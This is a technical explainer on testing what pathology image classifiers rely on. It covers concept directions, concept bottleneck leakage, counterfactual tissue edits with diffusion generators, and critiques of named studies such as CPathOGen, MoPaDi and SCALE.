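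Now suppose a researcher tests the direction (1, 1), which weights the two columns equally. Tiles with large nuclei have the values (1, 0) and tiles with small nuclei have (−1, 0), so the direction separates them perfectly. Copying the component along this direction from a large-nuclei tile to a small-nuclei tile adds (1, 1) to the second tile's values, which gives (0, 1). The score rises from 0 to 1 because the edit activated the second column, which is 0 in all real tissue. The test would therefore wrongly suggest that nuclear size controls the score.

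The slope along (1, 1) would be positive for the same reason, so concept directions can fail in this way too. To check for this, researchers can split the edit into its columns, or into parts that do and do not affect the output, and see whether the part that affects the output ever varies that much in real tiles. Deleting a single column of real data is less risky, because deleting a column that is always zero changes nothing.

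Not every study needs all of these checks. The controls matter more when more layers separate the feature from the output.

### Models that decide through named properties

Another solution is to build the model so that there is nothing to discover afterward. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a short list of named properties from the image, then computes its output from that list alone:

image → named properties → output.

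GleasonXAI, a prostate grading model from 2025, works in a similar way. According to *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, it predicts the gland patterns that pathologists would give as reasons and derives the Gleason pattern from them. It was trained on 1,015 tissue cores, each with outlines drawn by three pathologists, and its training targets reflect how much the pathologists agreed.

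In such a model, a user can overwrite the value for "cribriform glands" and see how the grade changes. No unnamed features can compensate, so the result describes the last step of the decision exactly. However, the model cannot use evidence that has no name. When the researchers removed all the named pattern 4 features from the sparse system, it still made about half of its pattern 4 calls. A strict bottleneck with the same names would have had to make those calls from the remaining named properties or miss them.

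A bottleneck can also let unnamed information through, a problem known as leakage. It happens because the predicted properties are usually decimal numbers, which have room for more than their names suggest. Suppose a grader has two properties, "nuclear size" and "nuclear atypia", and predicts them as

c₁ = A + 0.1D and c₂ = A − 0.1D,

where A is nuclear area and D is stain darkness, unrelated and with a variance of 1. Both predictions correlate with nuclear area at 0.995, so they would pass almost any test of accuracy. But 5(c₁ − c₂) = D, so a linear last layer can recover the stain exactly and grade by it. If all parts of the model learn together, and grading by stain improves the training score, training will favor such a solution. Learning the properties first and the grade afterward removes this incentive, but errors in the predicted properties can still carry information about the stain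 or the hospital.

One test for leakage is to replace the predicted properties with measured ones, or with a pathologist's ratings, and compute the grade again. If accuracy falls sharply even though the predictions were close to the measurements, the last layer was probably using other information in the predictions. Rounding the predictions to yes or no is a cruder test. In GleasonXAI, it would also discard legitimate information, because the intermediate values are meant to express disagreement among pathologists. Researchers can also try to predict the stain or the hospital from the predicted properties, then compare the accuracy with that of the same test on the measured properties.

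Even without leakage, the names describe only the second half of the model. The first half is an ordinary network, and it could estimate "nuclear size" from the darkness of the stain if the two were correlated in its training data. Overwriting the nuclear-size value would still change the grade as expected, but enlarging the nuclei in the image might not change it at all.

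## Changing the property in the image

Researchers can test the whole model, from the pixels to the grade, by changing one property of an image tile, such as the size of the nuclei. They run the unchanged model on the original tile and the altered one, called a counterfactual image, and compare the outputs. One pair is weak evidence because almost any edit to an image changes the output a little. A good test therefore increases and decreases the property by several amounts. Researchers also have to measure the altered images, because a program meant to enlarge nuclei may enlarge them too little or darken them as well.

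### Reading a series of edits

In the hypothetical example, a researcher starts with a tile whose tumor nuclei average 60 square microns and uses an image generator to make four more versions of it. The table shows invented results for the size-based and stain-based graders.

| Area requested | Area measured | Stain darkness (standard deviations from the original) | Change in score, size-based grader | Change in score, stain-based grader |
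|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 46 | −0.3 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| 50 | 53 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.2 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | 67 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| 80 | 73 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +0.8 |

Both scores rise steadily with the requested area. Random disturbances would put five outputs in the right order only once in 120 tries, so this dose-response pattern is much better evidence than a single pair. But the stain-based grader's scores rise because the generator darkened the nuclei as it enlarged them. Recoloring each version to match the darkness of the original would flatten those scores and leave the other grader's unchanged.

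The researcher should also calculate the slope from the measured areas. The size-based score changes by 2.7 while measured area changes by 27 square microns, a slope of 0.10 per square micron. Dividing by the requested range of 40 square microns would give 0.07 and understate the effect by about a third.

### Two ways to choose the edit

In this test, the researcher chose a property to change and observed the output. A researcher can also request a different output, such as a higher grade, and observe which properties of the image change. That approach can reveal properties nobody had thought to list, and it doesn't need a separate control for each one, but several properties usually change together. If the nuclei become larger, darker and more crowded when the researcher requests a higher grade, any of the three changes could have raised the score. Both invented graders could lead to such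 images if the generator had learned from tissue in which large nuclei also tend to be dark.

### A generator with controls for nuclei, layout and stain

*CPathOGen*, a preprint on breast cancer, starts with measurable tissue properties. The researchers trained a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image in many small steps, on 1.4 million tiles from 1,114 TCGA slides, one per patient. For each tile, they used CellViT++ to produce five maps showing where the tumor, inflammatory, epithelial, stromal and necrotic cells are, and 16 numbers for nuclear size, perimeter, eccentricity, solidity, sharpness of detail and color.

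To edit a tile, the researchers change part of its description, keep the rest and start from the same noise. They shift the numbers up or down by one or two standard deviations, and edit the maps by adding, removing or moving cells. Both images in a pair are synthetic, because the generator also redraws the unedited tile from its description, so artifacts that appear equally in both cannot explain a difference in output. But the results apply to a synthetic version of the tile, not to the patient's actual tissue.

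In its third role, CellViT++ compares the eight candidates the generator draws for a description and selects the one whose cells best match the requested map. If the results were measured only with CellViT++, a generator that had learned to exploit that model's errors would look accurate, so the researchers repeated the measurements with HoVer-Net and StarDist. The table lists rank correlations between requested and measured values for 1,000 starting tiles.

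| Property | CellViT++ | HoVer-Net | StarDist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cells, across tiles | 0.952 | 0.908 | 0.928 |
| Nuclear size, across tiles | 0.941 | 0.896 | 0.935 |
| Eccentricity, across tiles | 0.820 | 0.798 | 0.760 |
| Solidity, across tiles | 0.649 | 0.499 | 0.570 |
| Nuclear size, five versions of one tile (median) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Solidity, five versions of one tile (median) | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.500 |

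Cell number and nuclear size clearly change as requested, whichever tool measures them. Solidity changes less reliably, so a model's response to irregular nuclei is harder to interpret. All three tools could still make the same error, so researchers should also outline nuclei by hand in a few dozen edited tiles.

These are rank correlations, so a generator that delivered only a tenth of each requested change could also score 1.000.

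The published tables also cover only the property that the researchers edited. They do not show how much color, sharpness or cell number changed when the nuclei got larger, although the same tools measured all of these. A property can change in the image even if its number in the description stays the same, and the researchers acknowledge that properties outside the description may change too. The color measurements come only from the nuclei, so they would not detect a shift in the pink of the surrounding tissue. A table with a row for each edited property and a column for each measured property would show most of these unintended changes.

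### Responses of the breast cancer models

The researchers used these images to test classifiers that assign each breast tumor to one of four molecular subtypes. Each classifier combined a frozen encoder with a linear last layer. The response to an edit is half the sum of the absolute changes in the four subtype probabilities, so it is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if all the probability moves to other subtypes. The last column gives the share of tiles whose predicted subtype changed.

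| Edit | ResNet-50 | CTransPath | UNI2-h | Subtype changed, UNI2-h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear size | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.260 | 36% |
| Nuclear irregularity | 0.176 | 0.185 | 0.232 | 34% |
| Number of immune cells | 0.167 | 0.199 | 0.257 | 36% |
| Mixing of immune and tumor cells | 0.113 | 0.119 | 0.158 | 24% |
| Stain brightness | 0.169 | 0.218 | 0.246 | 35% |
| Rotation of the tile | 0.120 | 0.085 | 0.109 | 15% |

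Rotation is a useful baseline because it leaves the tissue unchanged. With UNI2-h, rotation changed the predicted subtype of 15 percent of tiles and editing nuclear size changed it for 36 percent, which is good evidence that this classifier responds to the size edit. With ResNet-50, the figures were 29 and 36 percent, so much of its response to the size edit may be general instability.

The researchers summarize each model by dividing its average response to the four biological edits by its average response to stain and rotation. This ratio was 1.07 for ResNet-50, 1.14 for CTransPath and 1.28 for UNI2-h, with all confidence intervals above 1. They conclude that the models are more sensitive to biology than to stain and rotation. However, the ratios exceed 1 only because the models respond weakly to rotation. Dividing by the response to stain brightness alone gives 0.92, 0.79 and 0.92, so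 all three models responded more strongly to stain brightness than to the average biological edit. This is a reason to distrust them in a laboratory that uses a different stain.

The ratio also depends on the sizes of the edits, and there is no common unit for comparing a change in the number of immune cells with a quarter turn of the image or a change of two standard deviations in stain brightness. Larger changes in the number of immune cells would probably have raised the ratio for the same models.

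The responses are unsigned averages over all edit sizes, so they can't show whether larger nuclei shift the prediction toward the aggressive basal subtype, or whether the effect grows with the size of the change. Testing either would require plotting each subtype's probability against measured nuclear area.

The largest edits are also the most likely to produce unrealistic tissue. Each edit starts from the tile's own value, so adding two standard deviations to a tile with larger-than-average nuclei gives sizes found in only about 2 percent of real tiles. This affects roughly half of all tiles, unless the software caps the values. The researchers tested realism on tiles generated with descriptions copied from real tissue, so the test doesn't show how realistic tiles are after edits of two standard deviations. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when two sets of images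 are more alike. It was 36.7 between generated and real tiles and 16.4 between two sets of real tiles.

### One tile among many

*CPathOGen* also tested models that predict survival from 16 tiles per patient, and the edits had almost no effect on them. Changing the number of immune cells in one of the 16 tiles moved the predicted five-year survival by an average of 0.6 percentage points with UNI2-h. This edit still had the largest effect of the six in all four survival models, reaching 2.0 points in PathLUPI.

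The model may still use immune cells even though these shifts are small. With UNI2-h, the survival model averages the representations of 16 tiles, so each tile supplies a sixteenth of its input. If the effects of making the same edit to all 16 tiles simply added up, the shift would be about 9 points. In the constructed example, raising feature 17 by one standard deviation changes the patient's score by 0.002 when done in one tile and by 1 when done in all 500.

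With mean pooling and a linear last layer, the effect on the patient's score is the average of the effects on the tiles, so the researcher can estimate it well by editing a random sample instead of all 500 tiles. This shortcut does not work with attention pooling, because editing a tile can also change the attention weights.

### Properties that cannot change alone

Researchers can't always change one property of a nucleus while holding the others fixed. A circle encloses the most area for a given perimeter, so a nucleus with a circularity of 0.90 can increase in area by at most 11 percent before its perimeter must grow too. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined how generators handle requests that ignore such geometric limits in *Explainable Pathomics Feature Visualization via Correlation-aware Conditional Feature Editing*. They trained on 28,809 images of single kidney nuclei, each with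 75 measured properties.

Two of the generators returned nearly the original image when given a new value for one property, such as nuclear area, and the original values for the other 74. The R² between requested and measured values was −0.66 for one generator and −0.42 for the other. A researcher who passed these images to a grader without measuring them first would have concluded that nuclear size does not affect the grade.

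Yang and colleagues solved this with a second network that learns which combinations of values occur in real nuclei. It moves the chosen property toward its target and adjusts related properties to match, which raised R² to 0.94. Because the edit changes several properties together, a response from the pathology model supports the claim that it uses nuclear size, but not that it uses area as distinct from perimeter. *CPathOGen* had the same problem. Its accuracy check changed nuclear size while keeping the perimeter value fixed, but the edits used to test the classifiers changed both, so the check measured a slightly different edit from the one used in those tests.

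Editing one property can also change unrelated ones. In a test with drawn ellipses whose brightness was independent of their size, editing the area shifted the brightness by about 0.2 on average with the new method and by more than 1.4 with StyleGAN2, an older type of generator. Such shifts are harder to avoid in tissue, because stain and nuclear size are often correlated in the generator's training images.

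### Asking for a different diagnosis

MoPaDi, a program by Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, starts from the output. An encoder turns a tile into 512 numbers, and a diffusion model can redraw the tile from these numbers and a noise pattern that preserves other details. A classifier uses the same 512 numbers. To push a tile toward another class, the program finds the direction d in which that class's score rises most steeply and takes a step:

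new z = z + α · k · d,

where k is a constant and α sets the size of the edit. It then redraws the tile with the noise unchanged.

At the larger edit sizes, the classifier assigned nearly every tile to the requested class: 98.8 percent for two types of lung cancer, 100 percent for two types of liver cancer and about 97 percent for two types of breast cancer. These rates are not evidence about tissue, because the edits follow the classifier's own slope and the researchers had increased α in preliminary runs until most tiles switched class.

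A check on colorectal cancer is more informative. The classifier in that check predicts microsatellite instability (MSI), a result of faulty DNA repair. The edited tiles also shifted the predictions of three other classifiers, built on UNI2, CONCH and Virchow2, in the intended direction. An edit that exploited a quirk of one network would be unlikely to do that. But all of the classifiers learned from the same patients, so they could share a shortcut.

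The edits changed many properties at once. Tiles edited toward high instability lost their glands, grew more solid, and gained mucin and immune cells, and their nuclei changed color. In edits from lobular to ductal breast cancer, the two reviewers noted darker nuclei in five of eight examples and larger tumor cells in three. This is the same ambiguity as with the two invented graders, and the images alone cannot resolve it.

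Features that remain after an edit can also be informative. Some edited lung tiles kept signs of squamous cancer even though the classifier now labeled them adenocarcinoma, so those signs were evidently not enough to preserve the original diagnosis.

Žigutytė and colleagues separated stain from the rest by recoloring. Write x for the original tile and y for the edited one. They gave x the stain of y, gave y the stain of x, and ran the classifier on both hybrids. With f for the class score, the stain's contribution is

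½ [f(x with new stain) − f(x) + f(y) − f(y with old stain)],

and the rest of the change, f(y) − f(x) minus that amount, belongs to the tissue. Edits toward high instability raised the score by a median of 8.9. The median contribution was 7.4 for tissue and 1.1 for stain, and tissue contributed more in all 108 patients.

The researchers conclude that the classifier relies mainly on morphology. This is well supported for the edits they made, though they note that recoloring does not separate stain from structure perfectly. The classifier may still be vulnerable to stain differences, because a new hospital's stain could differ from that of the training slides far more than these edits did. "Tissue" here also includes everything except stain, from glands to nuclear size. The classifier is also mediocre, with an AUC of 0.73 in cross-validation and 0.67 on frozen tissue from other patients.

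Pathologists took part in two checks. In a blinded test with 150 real and 150 synthetic tiles, four reviewers judged 41.7 percent of the synthetic tiles and more than 58 percent of the real tiles to be real, so the synthetic tiles were convincing but not indistinguishable from real ones. The survey of tissue changes was less strict. Reviewers saw each series in order, from the original to the final edit, and chose from a prepared list of expected properties. The published percentages count a property if at least one reviewer selected it. Shuffling the images would have made agreement with the textbooks more meaningful.

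### Editing across a whole slide

MoPaDi classifies each edited tile as if it were the patient's entire slide. *SCALE* tests how much of a real slide has to change. It edits tiles through a sparse autoencoder trained on UNI2-h representations. For each target class, it selects the feature most characteristic of that class in the tissue the classifier attends to. It averages the sparse codes of the ten tiles where that feature is most active to form a prototype, then shifts other tiles toward it. A diffusion model generates the altered tiles, and the slide classifier runs again.

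The researchers tested nine edit directions on 134 slides from 101 patients, editing the highest-attention tiles first. In the table, HPV stands for human papillomavirus, which causes some head and neck cancers.

| Edit | Average probability of the target class |
|---|---|
| Prostate, Gleason pattern 4 to 5 | above 0.9 after editing 1% of tiles |
| Colon, normal to tumor | close to 1 after 6% |
| Kidney, normal to tumor | close to 1 after 25% |
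| Breast and lung, normal to tumor | about 0.9 after 25% |
| Head and neck, HPV-positive to negative | close to 1 after 50% |
| Head and neck, HPV-negative to positive | 0.5 only after 50%, about 0.7 after 100% |

A fast response is desirable in the colon, because a slide with a small tumor is still a tumor slide. The difference between the two HPV directions is harder to explain. The classifier may need more evidence for a positive result, or the prototype for HPV-positive tissue may be less convincing.

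Probabilities also obscure part of the dose-response curve. In one kidney region, increasing the edit strength from 0 to 40 percent raised the tumor probability from 0.021 to 0.999. Between 40 and 100 percent, the chosen feature's activation nearly tripled, but the probability could barely rise further. Plotting the score before it is converted to a probability would avoid this.

The more serious problem is that the edit, the generator and the classifier all depend on UNI2-h. If the generator accurately draws the image that a set of UNI2-h numbers specifies, UNI2-h will return similar numbers for that image. The classifier would then respond to the direction the researchers chose in the representation, even if the visible tissue did not change in the way a pathologist would describe. Running the images through a classifier with a different encoder, as with MoPaDi, would test this.

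The prototype also contains whatever its ten tiles have in common, possibly including their stain. The researchers found that editing the tiles they chose had at least as large an effect as editing randomly chosen tiles in all nine directions. This comparison tests where the edit is applied, but not what it adds. An equally strong shift toward an unrelated prototype would control for the added content.

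They also tried changing only the chosen feature, which is a narrower edit and easier to interpret. This edit often caused artifacts or unintended changes, so they changed many features together to get plausible tissue.

Six pathologists reviewed 30 cases, with two reviewers per case, without knowing which method had produced each image. In 55 of 60 assessments, they rated the full method's image as the most plausible. The alternatives were the single-feature edits and a version with visible seams between tiles, so this result does not show that the images could be mistaken for real tissue. In 58 of 60 assessments, the reviewers found the edited image closer to the target class than the original was, so the intended change was visible, though other changes may have come with it.

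### Recoloring, removing and swapping real tissue

Recoloring a tile requires no generator and leaves every cell in place, so it is the simplest way to tell the two invented graders apart. The researcher recolors each tile in several steps, from the palest to the darkest stain found in hospitals. The stain-based grader's score changes with the color, while the size-based grader's score barely changes.

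Removing tiles tests whether a region affects the model's prediction. In 2024, *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* introduced HIPPO, a method that modifies which pieces of tissue a slide contains. Models that detect breast cancer metastases sometimes missed small tumors, and tissue without tumor could cause false predictions. Attention maps often highlighted regions that did not directly influence the prediction. But removing a tile or covering a highlighted region changes many properties at once.

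With mean pooling, removing a single tile also has very little effect. If the slide's score s is the average of n tile scores, removing tile i changes it by

(s − sᵢ) / (n − 1).

In a slide with 500 tiles, removing one tile that scores 10 points above the average lowers the slide's average score by only 0.02. Researchers should therefore remove whole groups of tiles, such as the 100 with the largest tumor nuclei. They should compare the effect with that of removing 100 tiles that have ordinary-sized nuclei but the same stain and tumor fraction.

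Swapping tiles comes closer to testing one property. The researcher replaces tiles that have large nuclei with tiles from the same slide that have smaller nuclei but similar cell density, tumor fraction and color. All the tissue is real and comes from one laboratory, but the tiles may still differ in something nobody measured, such as the texture of the nuclei. Generated edits start from the same tile but may contain artifacts. If both methods change the grade by a similar amount per square micron of nuclear area, nuclear size is more likely to be the cause, because otherwise the artifacts in the edits and the unmeasured differences in the swaps would have to produce similar effects.
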